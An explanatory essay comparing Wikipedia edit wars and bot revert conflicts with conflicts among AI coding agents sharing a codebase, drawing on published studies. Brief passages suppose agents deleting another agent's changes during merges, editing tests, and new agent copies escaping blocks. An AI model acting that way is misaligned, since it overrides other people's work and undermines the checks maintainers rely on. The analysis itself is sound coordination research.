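# What Wikipedia's edit wars and bot conflicts suggest for AI agents sharing a codebase

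## How a wiki page and a code repository are shared

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone may edit. Since it opened in 2001, some editors who disagreed about a page's content have repeatedly undone each other's changes, which Wikipedians call an edit war. Bots, which are programs that edit from their own accounts by fixed rules, have also repeatedly undone each other's edits. Wikipedia's software keeps nearly every version of every page, so anyone can study these conflicts and the rules that volunteers wrote to contain them.

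Programmers share files too, and many now give part of the work to coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run code with little step-by-step direction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that September, according to the news site Infobae. Once agents write most of a program, they will also make most of the changes that conflict. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* that the people who sent those agents may not know of one another.

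### A change to a Wikipedia article

Suppose a Wikipedia article about a bridge says it opened in 1887, and a reader finds an 1889 newspaper report of the opening ceremony. She clicks "Edit", changes the year, types a reason in the edit summary (a short note that stays attached to the change) and publishes. On most pages nobody has to approve the edit, and the next person to open the article reads 1889.

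The old text survives in the revision history, which lists saved versions with the time, editor and edit summary of each. A second editor who trusts the earlier date can revert, which means undoing another editor's change in whole or in part. Wikipedia's help page on reverting describes several ways to do this. The editor can retype the old year, or open an old version and save it again, which also removes anything others have added since. The "undo" link removes one edit and keeps later ones, unless they overlap with it. Rollback, a tool for administrators and some other editors, takes one click to remove all the latest consecutive edits by the last person who changed the page. It leaves only an automatic summary, so a well-meaning editor may take it as an accusation of vandalism. Software can detect a revert that restores an exact earlier version, called an identity revert, by comparing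 versions. Identity reverts are much easier to count than reverts typed by hand with a few words changed.

Every article has a separate talk page for discussing its content, and under Wikipedia's edit warring policy the two editors should discuss the bridge there. The policy also limits each editor to three reverts per page in 24 hours. Administrators, who are volunteer editors with extra tools, enforce it. They can block accounts, protect pages against editing and delete pages, according to Wikipedia's page on administrators. A block stops an account or an internet address from editing. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, it can cover the whole site or only a handful of pages, and it can last a day or have no set end, but the blocked editor can still read everything. Administrators are supposed to block to prevent further damage, never to punish, and never in a content dispute in which they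 have taken a side.

Wikipedia has stricter rules for bots than for people, because bots can edit far faster and each of their edits gets less scrutiny. Its bot policy requires each bot to have a separate account, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, and a volunteer committee has to approve each task. The person who runs the bot is responsible for its edits and for repairing the damage if it malfunctions. By convention, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval, which still allows 28,800 a day.

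If two people edit the same article at once, the software compares both texts with the version they started from when the second person publishes. It merges changes to different parts of the page. Changes to the same lines produce an edit conflict, in which the second editor sees both versions and has to reconcile them by hand. This keeps editors from overwriting each other by accident, but edit wars consist of deliberate overwriting, and an editor who opens the article after the save can delete the new sentence without getting a warning.

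### A change to a code repository

A repository holds a program's files and their history. Many projects keep theirs with Git, a free version-control program. Git records history as commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the project with an author, a date and a message that serves the same purpose as a Wikipedia edit summary. According to its glossary, Git stores states of the project rather than changes, much as Wikipedia keeps successive versions of a page. But a commit covers the whole project, while a Wikipedia revision covers a single page.

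Programmers and agents sharing a code repository don't need to work on the live version. Each takes a separate working copy of the files and starts a branch, a line of development with its own latest commit. A repository can hold any number of branches, and the team usually builds the product from one called "main". An agent can break the code on its own branch without affecting colleagues or users.

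Suppose a program displays a list of names with the Python expression `sorted(names)`. Python puts capital letters before lowercase ones, so "Zoe" comes before "adam", and a user complains. A programmer starts a branch and changes the line to `sorted(names, key=str.lower)`, which compares the names as if they were all lowercase. She commits the change and pushes it, which copies her commits to the shared repository. Then she opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that others can examine before it joins the main version.

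On GitHub, which hosts many projects' repositories, colleagues can comment on individual lines of the proposal and automated checks can run against it, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. The checks that matter most here are tests, small programs that run a piece of the code and compare the result with the right answer. A test for the new line might sort "Zoe" and "adam" and fail unless "adam" comes first. The page's merge status shows missing approvals and anything else blocking the merge, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*. In some projects, a proposal needs at least one approving review and must pass every required test, and Microsoft's training page *What are pull requests?* says the merge button stays disabled until then.

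Once somebody merges the request, Git combines the branch with main. If the new order annoys people, the command `git revert` creates another commit that reverses the first, and both stay in the history. In a project with required reviews, that reversal needs its own pull request, so undoing a change takes about as much work as making it. On Wikipedia, reverting is usually much easier than writing, since an editor can undo an hour of somebody's work with one click.

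When two people finish work at once, Git accepts the first push and rejects the second, because the shared branch now has commits that the second sender's copy lacks. The second sender has to fetch and merge those commits before pushing again, unless they force the push. According to Git's manual, any area that only one side changed goes straight into the merged result. Where both sides changed the same area, Git leaves both versions in the file between markers, and a person or an agent has to decide on the final text. This is a merge conflict, the counterpart of Wikipedia's edit conflict. Neither kind of conflict occurs when an agent starts from the newest version and deletes a colleague's line.

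### Three ways for two changes to clash

The simplest conflict occurs when two edits change the same text. Mediratta and colleagues illustrate it with two requests about one sorting function. One person asks an agent to make the sort ignore capitals, and another asks a second agent for descending order. Neither agent sees the other's request. In the program above, the first agent would write `sorted(names, key=str.lower)` and the second `sorted(names, reverse=True)`. Both edits are correct, but they replace the same line, so the merge stops. Anyone who has read both requests can write `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=True)` in a minute. An agent that has read only its own request has no obvious reason to keep the other line, and if it deletes that line to resolve the conflict, it has in effect reverted the other agent's edit.

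A semantic conflict, in which two changes merge cleanly but do not work together, is harder to see. Suppose the program already sorts names without regard to capitals, so that "adam" comes before "Zoe". One agent switches the list to descending order. In another file, a second agent adds a feature that greets whoever comes first in the alphabet, by taking the first name on the list. Because the agents changed no common line, Git merges their work without reporting a conflict, and the program greets Zoe. Each agent's own tests passed because each ran them on a copy that lacked the other's change. Mediratta and colleagues give the example of a lookup function that returns a list when the code calling it expects a dictionary, a different data structure. Only a test that runs both pieces together will expose such a fault, and someone has to think of writing that test.

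Other conflicts begin before anyone writes code, when agents receive instructions that can't both be followed as written. For example, one agent is told to sort a list from A to Z by default, and another is told to sort it from Z to A. A merge tool can't resolve this, because the two people who gave the instructions must settle whose preference wins or who will accept an alternative.

Many apparent contradictions can be reconciled. Mediratta and colleagues built ParallACT, a set of test problems for coding agents in which "contradictory" pairs of requests have obvious solutions that exclude each other and a less obvious one that satisfies both. In one simplified example, the obvious ways to add two features to a function, field selection and compact output, use the same argument position. Giving each feature its own parameter avoids the conflict, but somebody has to know of both requests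 to think of this.

All of this happens on Wikipedia as well. If two editors rewrite the first sentence of the bridge article at once, they get an edit conflict. If one editor corrects the opening year to 1889 while another adds, three paragraphs down, that the bridge was two years old when the railway arrived in 1889, the software accepts both edits and the article contradicts itself. When one editor insists on 1887 and the other on 1889, a third version that gives each date with its source may satisfy both. A dispute over the article's title is harder to settle this way, because a page has only one title.

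### Differences between the wiki and the repository

A Wikipedia edit usually goes live at once, so readers see every round of an edit war, and the edit warring policy lists their confusion among the harms of edit warring. Code can wait on a branch. Two incompatible versions of a sorting function can sit on separate branches for weeks without harming anyone. The difficulty comes later, when the branches have drifted apart and somebody has to merge them. But if people set up several agents to work in one shared folder without branches, the agents are in much the same position as editors on a live page.

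Most prose can't be tested the way code can. An editor can check a date against a source, but no program can determine whether a paragraph is fair to both sides of a border dispute. Mediratta and colleagues limited their experiments to code for this reason, and they name collaborative writing among the tasks that lack reliable tests of whether the combined result is correct. Tests can therefore settle some disputes in a repository that Wikipedia editors would have to settle by discussion. It is less clear how many, because tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check, agents can edit them, and they can't establish which behaviour is right when one agent wants a list sorted from A to Z and another wants Z to A.

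The parts of a program also depend on each other more tightly than the parts of an article. One wrong line can stop a program from running, whereas an article with a wrong year in one paragraph is still readable. This makes reverting riskier in code, because other people may have built on a change by the time somebody undoes it, and the revert then breaks their work too.

Coding agents also act faster than human editors. A person has to notice a change and come back to the page, while an agent can rewrite a line in seconds and could use up a day's allowance of three reverts before its operator notices. Wikipedia's bots are just as quick, but they follow fixed rules. The bot policy generally keeps unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, whereas coding agents make such changes routinely.

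Operators can also copy agents. Wikipedia's revert limit applies to each person, so an editor with three accounts gets no more reverts than an editor with one. A repository with a similar limit would have to count reverts by operator, and the name on a commit may not reveal who the operator is. Blocks are probably also less of a deterrent to agents. They deter an editor who remembers the last block and wants to keep editing, but a new copy of an agent has no record of an earlier copy's block unless someone includes it in the instructions.

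Finally, agents may share one operator, unlike the two sides in most edit wars. A single operator can send all the requests to a central planner, which in the sorting example would receive both requirements and coordinate the edits to the line. Mediratta and colleagues argue that this breaks down in large projects, where thousands of people would have to route their requests through one planner that slows everyone down and can fail. That seems right for a big company's shared code, but much less so for a team of five. When agents answer to different people, their position is closest to that of Wikipedia's editors, but they have less freedom to give way. An editor who is tired of arguing about a bridge can let the other date stand, while an agent is carrying out somebody else's request and may fail at its task if it yields.

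## Edit wars between people

An edit war over the bridge's opening year would begin with one correction and one revert. Many disputes end there or move to the talk page. But the first editor may restore 1889 without discussing it. The second editor's revert is then "reciprocated", because each has reverted the other, and neither has given the other a reason to change their mind. Each now knows the other is watching the page. After a few more rounds, other people notice, and some join in by restoring the version they prefer.

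The revert function was originally meant for quickly undoing vandalism, which is deliberate damage such as insults or nonsense, but experienced editors also use it against each other (*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, 2024). By 2010, reverts made up about 10% of all edits (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, *Don't Bite the Newbies*, 2011).

Events outside Wikipedia can start disputes too. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) cites research that found reverts increased in every language edition in the first week after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. On the English article, editors disagreed about whether to list countries that had sent Ukraine weapons as belligerents.

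### How long edit wars last and who wins

In *Dynamics of Edit War Sequences in Wikipedia*, Chhabra, Kaur and Iyengar (2020) examined 1,208 articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial and found 96,734 chains of consecutive reverts in which editors override each other. Nearly half of these chains had only two reverts, where somebody removes a change and its author restores it. About 1,270 had ten or more.

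The longest edit war took place in April 2008 on the article about Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the first president of Turkey, with 105 reverts in two days. A user replaced the whole article with a passage attacking him. ClueBot, a bot that removes vandalism, restored the old text. The user reverted the bot several times, and others joined in until 20 accounts had taken part. The page alternated between about 90,000 and 4,000 bytes, and the old article survived in the end. Chhabra and colleagues count this as an edit war, but many Wikipedians would probably call removing an entire article vandalism, and a list of reverts isn't enough to tell which it was.

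Some edit wars end in compromise. Others end when one side gives up, or when an administrator blocks an editor or protects the page. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) read arguments on talk pages for *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* and concluded that editors rarely settled them on the merits. The arguments typically ended because an outsider stepped in, people got tired, or one side clearly outnumbered the other. This was an impression from reading, and they didn't count how often each ending occurred.

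Chhabra and colleagues counted whose version was left standing in 33,142 edit wars in which each revert undid only the edit just before it. The person who made the first revert won 59% of the time. They then trained a program to predict the winner from the two editors' past activity and the wording of the disputed text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for always picking the first reverter, so these features help predict the winner, but only a little. The study can't explain why the losing editor stopped, because the sequence of reverts looks the same whether that editor was persuaded, got bored or was blocked by an administrator. It also covers only complete reverts, so it misses editors who undo part of a change.

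### A measure of controversy

Counting reverts can be a misleading way to find disputed articles. By late 2009 the English article on Benjamin Franklin had about 1,800 reverts and "Israel and the apartheid analogy" had about 1,300, yet the Franklin article had developed peacefully. In *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011) wanted a single number that would rank the apartheid article as the more disputed of the two.

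Their software first finds identity reverts. It keeps only pairs of editors who have each reverted the other on that article. For each pair it takes the smaller of the two editors' edit counts on the article. It leaves out the pair with the largest value, adds up the rest and multiplies the sum by the number of editors involved in mutual reverts:

M = E × Σ min(a, b)

Here E is the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts, and a and b are the numbers of edits that the two members of a pair made to the article. Suppose six editors form three pairs, and the less active editors in those pairs have made 40, 90 and 10 edits to the article. The formula drops the 90, adds 40 and 10, and multiplies by six, so M is 300.

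Taking the smaller count reduces the weight of vandals, because administrators usually block them before they have made many edits. If a vandal with two edits and a veteran with 2,000 revert each other, the pair adds only 2 to the sum, whereas two veterans with 900 and 1,200 edits add 900. Vandals still affect the result because each one also raises E. If a vandal with two edits trades reverts with one of the six editors in the example, M rises from 300 to 7 × 52 = 364. Sumi and colleagues concede that at values of around 200 their measure picks up as much vandalism as edit warring.

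Dropping the largest pair excludes conflicts between only two people. If two people revert each other for a year and nobody else joins in, theirs is the only pair, so nothing is left to add up and M is zero. That suits researchers looking for articles that whole groups are fighting over. It would be a bad choice for a repository, because a team would want to find two agents that keep overwriting each other's changes to a function.

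Sumi and colleagues tested M by having people judge random samples of 30 articles at several scores. The judges found 8 of the 30 controversial at M = 50, 18 at M = 1,000 and 29 at M = 5,600. The researchers set their threshold at 1,000, so a good share of the articles just above it are false alarms. Of the 30 articles with the highest M in each of five languages, an average of 95% were controversial. The average was 92% for rankings by mutual reverts, in which two editors revert each other, 85% for rankings by all reverts and 61% for rankings by edits. Most of the improvement over counting edits therefore came from counting reverts instead. Counting only mutual reverts added seven percentage points, and the rest of the formula added three. Nobody knows how many real disputes M misses, because finding out would take tens of thousands of human judgments.

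Later papers changed the formula. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, Török and colleagues, 2014) keeps the largest pair and multiplies by the number of people who have edited the article. If 100 people had edited the article in the example, this version would give 100 × 140 = 14,000 instead of 300, so values from different papers aren't comparable.

Any automatic count of conflicts needs checking by hand. In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) searched for scientific references that at least two editors had added or removed three or more times within a week. Of the 100 hits they inspected, only 33 were real disputes. Most of the others came from faulty records in the database that logged the changes. After the researchers compared the article texts directly, 88 of another 100 hits were real. Someone counting conflicts between agents from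 a repository's logs could easily make a similar mistake.

### How much conflict there is

Yasseri and colleagues applied M to the 3.2 million articles in a January 2010 copy of English Wikipedia. They excluded articles with fewer than 1,000 characters or fewer than 100 edits as too short or evidently free of conflict, which left about 223,000. About 12,000 of these scored above 1,000, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. They concluded from this that close to 99% of English articles develop peacefully.

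That figure is correct but makes edit wars look a little too rare, because most of the 3.2 million articles had too few edits for a war. Among the 223,000 busier articles, about 5% were above the threshold. The 5% figure is probably the better guide to a file that many agents edit every day.

Yasseri and colleagues also measured how unevenly edits are spaced, using the formula B = (σ − m)/(σ + m), where m is the average time between edits and σ is the standard deviation of those times. B is −1 for perfectly regular edits, about 0 for randomly timed ones, and closer to 1 for short bursts separated by long silences. All kinds of articles had bursts of editing, and B for all edits together barely separated disputed articles from peaceful ones, but B for mutual reverts alone separated them clearly.

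Conflict over the life of an article followed one of three patterns. In the first, it builds up, peaks and dies down, and the text then stays settled. In the second, wars and truces alternate. In a sample of 44 articles about settled facts, which outside events were unlikely to disturb, wars were an average of 1,300 edits apart. In the third pattern, which included the articles on anarchism and Barack Obama, the fighting never stopped. Most controversial articles followed the first or third pattern, and those with the highest values of M all followed the third. That last result is partly due to how M works. It hardly ever goes down, so an article whose editors keep fighting will end up with a high score whatever the reason.

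A few people do most of the fighting. On many articles, the five pairs who reverted each other most accounted for more than half of M for long periods. The endless wars were the exception, because new people kept replacing those who left. Yasseri and colleagues concluded that newcomers and outside events keep these wars going. That fits the pattern, but the reverse is also possible, since a famous fight may attract newcomers.

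These numbers are old. Yang and colleagues provide more recent figures, but only for disputes involving scientific references. Of the 609,256 articles created since 2018 that they examined, they confirmed such disputes in 1,669, or about 0.3%. The community has also changed. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, followed English Wikipedia until July 2025 and found that discussion and governance had declined relative to article editing, and that a shrinking core of editors did a growing share of that work. It is hard to say whether 5% of busy articles would still be above the threshold.

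### A model of tolerance and newcomers

Török, Iñiguez and colleagues (2012), in *Opinions, Conflicts and Consensus*, built a mathematical model to see how such patterns could arise. Each editor has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and the article has a position A on the same scale. Iñiguez and colleagues give the example of the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both South Korea and Japan claim. An opinion of 0 would mean that they belong to one country and 1 that they belong to the other. The model repeats two steps with editors picked at random:

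- Two editors talk. If their opinions differ by less than a tolerance of 0.2, they meet halfway, so editors at 0.4 and 0.5 both move to 0.45. If the gap is wider, neither moves.
- One editor reads the article. If A differs from her opinion by more than a second tolerance, ε, she edits it, and A becomes A + μ(x − A). Otherwise she accepts the article and moves towards it, so that x becomes x + μ(A − x). The number μ sets how far each step goes.

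With ε = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, an editor at 0.9 finds an article at 0.5 too far from her view and moves it to 0.7. An edit war starts when an editor at 0.2 moves it down to 0.45 and the first editor moves it back up to 0.675. But if the first editor rereads the article while it is still at 0.7, she finds it acceptable, and her own opinion moves from 0.9 to 0.8.

With a fixed group of editors, the article always reaches a position that everyone tolerates, because there is always some chance that one dissatisfied editor makes several edits in a row and brings the article close enough to her view that she starts to move with it. How long this takes depends mainly on μ. When μ is small, the article stays near the majority view while editors at the extremes keep contesting it, and the time to consensus grows exponentially with the number of editors. At intermediate values, the article swings from side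 to side and soon settles near one of the extremes. When μ and ε are both large, the editors at the extremes move to the majority view.

The outcome changes when Török and colleagues add newcomers, by giving every editor a fixed chance of being replaced by someone with a random opinion. One newcomer with an extreme view usually causes a short dispute, because the article can shift a little until everybody tolerates it. According to Iñiguez and colleagues, the long disputes occur when there are extremists at both ends. Lasting conflict begins roughly when new editors arrive as fast as a fixed group can settle a dispute. If settling takes 50 rounds, the article is mostly at peace when a newcomer arrives every 200 rounds, but when one arrives every 20, the next dispute starts before the last one is over. Newcomers can't disrupt the peace at all if ε is greater than 1/(2 − μ), but with μ = 0.1,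 editors would then have to tolerate an article more than halfway across the scale from their own view.

Török and colleagues varied tolerance and turnover in their model and reproduced all three patterns in Wikipedia's data: a single war, repeated wars and endless war. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish that Wikipedia works this way. Nobody can measure the editors' opinions, so the researchers could compare only the general shape of the curves. The model also has no revert limit and no page protection.

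If the model is roughly right, conflicts between coding agents may be harder to end than conflicts between people. The editors in the model stop fighting because their views shift towards an article they can accept, but an agent's request stays the same however often it reads the file. A new agent that doesn't know about an earlier compromise also resembles a newcomer with a random opinion, and an operator can start dozens of them in a day.

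### Searching for what sets off a bad period

DeDeo (2016), in *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia*, tried to find the moments when a page switches between calm and conflict, and then checked what was happening around those moments. He turned the histories of 62 of the most-edited pages into strings of letters, with R for an edit that restores an earlier version and C for any other edit. He then fitted a hidden Markov model to each string. The model assumes that the page is always in one of several unseen states, each with its own probability of producing an R and its own probabilities of moving to the other states. A computer searches for the probabilities that best fit the string.

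The states fell into two clusters. Reverts were about 2.5 times as common in the first as in the second, and edits in the first usually came faster. Pages rarely crossed between clusters. On average, a page stayed in the same one for about 1,200 edits, or 190 days. The article on George W. Bush crossed only 16 times in more than 45,000 edits.

Long runs of reverts, which usually mean an edit war, were typical of the calmer cluster. In the high-conflict cluster, somebody typically made a new edit, somebody else reverted it, and the same thing happened to the next edit. Much of this, but not all, was vandalism and its repair. DeDeo looked closely at nine days on Hillary Clinton's page in 2007 and found twelve such pairs of edits and reverts. Six of the reverts removed vandalism, five rejected the work of a single editor who seemed to mean well, and one was unclear. So a page can go through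 a period of high conflict without much edit warring, if regular editors keep reverting new contributions.

DeDeo found little that set off the switches. Users with a record of blocks dominated the editing around 212 of the 710 switches to high conflict, compared with 208 expected by chance. Spikes in news coverage coincided with 146 of 1,367 switches, compared with 126 expected by chance. Page protection was more clearly linked to the switches, but still only weakly. There was also no unusual influx of new users. About 20% of the users active in the 100 edits before a switch were also active in the 100 edits after it, slightly more than at an arbitrary point in a page's history.

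DeDeo thinks that last finding may be compatible with Török and colleagues' explanation, though it seems to count against it. If steady turnover keeps a page close to the border between peace and war, the page can tip into war without any sudden influx. This may be true, but it would be hard to disprove. His tests detect sudden triggers well because they compare the timing of events, but they are poor at detecting slow ones, such as a gradual change in who watches the page. He also studied 62 of Wikipedia's busiest pages, which may not behave like the rest.

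### What a revert does to the editor

Halfaker and colleagues studied what happens to editors after someone reverts their work. They sampled 400,000 edits from English Wikipedia's history up to January 2010, each by a different registered editor. Other editors had reverted half of these edits for reasons other than vandalism. The researchers then compared each editor's activity in the week before with their activity in the four weeks after.

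In the first week, reverted editors cut their activity by about 0.1 standard deviations, while editors in the comparison group increased theirs by about 0.3. Reverted editors' odds of still editing eight weeks later were an estimated half those of the comparison group, roughly, after allowing for experience and the size of the edit. Editors with more than a year's experience recovered within two weeks. Those with less than a month's experience needed more than four, and the loss was greater when a veteran had reverted them. After a revert, people also wrote less on other editors' talk pages, though they discussed articles about as much as before.

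Reverted editors who stayed did better work by Wikipedia's standards. Other editors reverted about 11% of edits at first, and this share fell by about four percentage points for the reverted group. This was partly because they became more cautious, changing fewer words at a time and removing less long-standing text. But they also produced more lasting text, measured by how many words they added and how many later versions those words survived. This increase held on average even when Halfaker and colleagues included editors who had quit, and they concluded that reverting does Wikipedia more good than harm overall.

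The study compares groups that may have differed from the start. Someone whose edit gets reverted may already have been losing interest, or may be a poor editor whom the others were glad to see go. The researchers adjusted for experience and for features of the edit, but they couldn't revert people at random. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) describes a 2012 experiment that randomly varied the warning newcomers received after a revert. The most effective message depended on why the newcomer had joined. This is good evidence that the wording matters, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of the revert itself. Newcomers are also hard to keep by other means. In a later trial with about 244,000 newcomers across 27 Wikipedia communities, a homepage with suggested tasks led slightly more people to make a first edit but had no effect on how many stayed.

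A coding agent won't quit because somebody deleted its work, so maintainers can probably revert agents' changes more freely than Wikipedia can revert newcomers' edits. The benefit is less certain, because Wikipedia's editors became more careful after a revert, but an agent will repeat a rejected change if its instructions are the same and nobody has told it why the change was rejected.

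## Bots that reverted other bots

If another bot undoes a Wikipedia bot's edit, the first bot will make the same edit on its next visit unless its operator has changed the code. Two bots with opposing rules can therefore keep undoing each other's work for as long as both are running. Two studies of Wikipedia's records reached almost opposite conclusions about such conflicts. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) reported that bots revert each other a lot, sometimes for years. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) repeated the count with newer data, examined individual cases and found that nearly all of these reverts were routine maintenance.

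### The first count

Tsvetkova and colleagues used the edit histories of 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They began with 6,627 accounts that had some spelling of "bot" in their names or had official bot status, then checked the accounts' user pages, which left 1,549 bots with known owners. They counted identity reverts in articles, excluding cases where a bot reverted itself or where a bot and its owner reverted each other.

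Over the ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted other people an average of three times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. These averages mostly reflect how much the bots edited. Bots make far more edits than people do, and a smaller share of their edits are reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that the gap between the German and Portuguese bots disappears after accounting for how much more the Portuguese bots edit. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017), still presented the low German figure as a sign of relative efficiency.

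To see how relations between two bots develop, the researchers drew a line for each pair. It starts at zero, rises by one whenever bot A reverts bot B, and falls by one whenever B reverts A. Three numbers describe the line:

- Latency is the average time between one revert and the next, on a logarithmic scale.
- Imbalance is |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are the numbers of reverts that each bot made.
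- Reciprocity is the number of times the line changes direction, divided by a + b − 1, which is the most changes possible.

If A and B take turns reverting each other, six times in total, the line goes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Imbalance is 0 and reciprocity is 5/5, or 1. If A reverts B five times and B then reverts A once, the line goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4. Imbalance is 4/6, or about 0.67, and reciprocity is 1/5, or 0.2. Bots tended to be closer to the first pattern than people were. In most pairs of people, one person did all the reverting.

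Reverts between two bots typically came a month apart, while those between two people typically came two minutes, a day or a year apart. Tsvetkova and colleagues think bots are slower because they work through articles systematically and have to pause between edits, whereas people use software that alerts them to changes on the pages they follow.

These formulas combine two bots' reverts of each other across all articles. If bot A reverts bot B on the article about Estonia, and a month later B reverts A on the article about Niels Bohr, the line rises and then falls as it would in an edit war, even though the two reverts are unrelated.

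Most of the reverts involved bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Estonia to the German one. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that the bots clashed because the editions have slightly different naming rules, and because volunteers create and run bots individually with no formal way to coordinate. The number of reverts between bots rose throughout the decade, and the share of pairs that had reverted each other did not fall. The researchers took this as a sign that owners were not noticing conflicts any faster. They believed the conflict had since ended, because in 2013 many editions began taking these links from a shared database, Wikidata.

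In an interview with two of the researchers, *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), Yasseri said that conflicts between people escalate quickly and then fade, while bots undo each other's work steadily, possibly for years. This fairly describes the data, but routine upkeep would also produce a steady flow of reverts.

### The second count

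In *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017), Halfaker objected that the first team had never examined what the bots were changing. Two people who revert each other often disagree about the text, but nobody had checked whether the same is true of bots. He also disputed Yasseri's remark to the news agency Sputnik that the main cause was a lack of central supervision, noting that English Wikipedia has a Bot Approvals Group and many other editions have something similar.

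Halfaker and Geiger, an ethnographer, then did a full replication. Both had been Wikipedia volunteers for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site. They knew the records unusually well, but they weren't neutral about Wikipedia. They published their code and data so that others could check the work.

Geiger and Halfaker found 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016. Of these, 561,936 were in articles, and the rest, about 39%, were on other pages such as discussions and request queues. The article reverts made up no more than 1% of the bots' edits to articles in any of the seven languages.

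Half of the reverted edits in articles had stood for more than 62 days, and on English Wikipedia the median was 138 days. Geiger and Halfaker measured how long each edit lasted, so these figures aren't comparable with the month that Tsvetkova and colleagues reported, which was the time from one revert by a pair of bots to the pair's next revert, on any article. If a bot's edit stands for a year before another bot undoes it, something has probably changed in the meantime. But a long wait doesn't rule out a conflict, since one of the bots may visit the page only occasionally.

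The researchers also counted how often each pair of bots met on the same article. For 93.9% of the reverts, the reverted bot never reverted back on that article. Another 4.5% were in exchanges where it reverted back once, and 1.48%, or 8,304 reverts, were in exchanges of more than two reverts. These figures can be consistent with the finding that bots reciprocate more than people do. If A reverts B on fifty articles and B reverts A on fifty others, their reverts balance overall, even though neither bot reverted back on the same article.

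### Why bots undo correct edits

Xqbot and DarknessBot are a good example, because they were named as bots in conflict in interviews about the first study. Both bots repair redirects, which are pages that send readers to another title. For instance, looking up "Obama" leads to the article "Barack Obama". When an editor renames an article, the old title becomes a redirect to the new one. If the article is renamed again, the oldest title leads to another redirect. A bot can fix this "double redirect" by pointing the oldest title straight at the article.

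The article on relations between Japan and the United States originally had a hyphen in its title. Three editors then renamed it in turn, and the page with the old hyphenated title had to keep up:

| Date | What an editor did | What a bot did | Where the hyphenated title then led |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Replaced the hyphen with a dash | Nothing | "Japan–United States relations" |
| February 2009 | Put spaces around the dash | Xqbot updated the redirect | "Japan – United States relations" |
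| September 2009 | Removed the spaces, citing the style manual | DarknessBot updated the redirect | "Japan–United States relations" |

DarknessBot's edit restored exactly the text that Xqbot had replaced, so software counts it as an identity revert. The same renaming led to 24 more identity reverts on other redirects to the article within a few minutes. Both bots were doing what their operators wanted, and they were running the same published code. If Xqbot had arrived first in September, it would have made the same edit, and Tsvetkova and colleagues would have excluded it as a self-revert. The only disagreement was between the people who renamed the article, and even they may just have been following a style manual that had changed.

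Links between language editions used to work in the same way. When somebody renamed an English article, bots updated the link to it in all the other editions. If somebody changed the name back, bots restored the old link, so one person's decision produced a revert in each edition where such bots were active. This may also explain why the same articles kept appearing among the most contested in different languages, which Tsvetkova and colleagues had seen as evidence of conflict across languages.

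Some bots undo each other's work because their operators designed them to. When an administrator protects a page, one bot adds a notice saying so, and another removes the notice when the protection ends, usually after 7 or 30 days. English Wikipedia also has a page where people and bots report vandals to administrators. Some bots add reports, and others delete them once an administrator has decided. Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 reverts between bots on that page.

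### Sorting reverts by edit summary

Nobody could read all 561,936 reverts, so Geiger and Halfaker sorted them by edit summary. English Wikipedia requires bots to describe their task in the summary, and a bot usually repeats the same phrases. The researchers identified more than 60 patterns of wording and assigned each to a type of work. They checked the changes in a random sample from each type, using 1% of the reverts for the largest types and 100 reverts for the smaller ones. When a pattern matched the wrong type of edit, they refined it and tried again.

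Redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. About 3.5% fitted no pattern, had the word "revert" in the summary, or belonged to conflicts the researchers had identified by hand, so they concluded that at most 4% were real conflicts. For a stricter estimate, they kept only cases in which the two bots had more than one revert on the same page and the undone edit was less than 180 days old. This left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5% of the total. Of these, 1,732 belonged to known conflicts, 313 had "revert" in the summary, and 962 remained unexplained.

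Both estimates assume that work on redirects and language links is never a conflict. But nearly 26,900 reverts of these two types also met the stricter conditions, meaning that the bots had undone each other's work on the same page fairly quickly. In some cases, the two bots may have had different rules about which foreign article to link to, which is close to what Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected. The random samples would have contained few of these quick exchanges, because most reverts of both types were slow and unanswered. So 0.5% may be too low, and the true share could even exceed 4%, though it would be only a little over 5% if all these reverts were part of a conflict.

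Edit summaries can also be wrong, because a bot posts the summary its developer wrote for the task even when a fault makes the bot do something else.

### Three real conflicts

Mathbot updated 54 alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics every day. In Wikipedia's markup, a link can contain just the name of the target page, or the name followed by the text that readers see. Mathbot always wrote both, even when they were identical, so its link to the Greek philosopher Xenocrates contained his name twice. FrescoBot removed such repetitions. Every month or two it shortened the links on the lists, and at the next daily update Mathbot lengthened them again. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012 and included 41 reverts.

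Two contradictory formatting rules caused the conflict. The two developers didn't fundamentally disagree, and readers saw the same link text either way, which probably helps explain why nobody noticed for more than two years. The conflict ended when somebody raised it on a talk page and a developer fixed the code.

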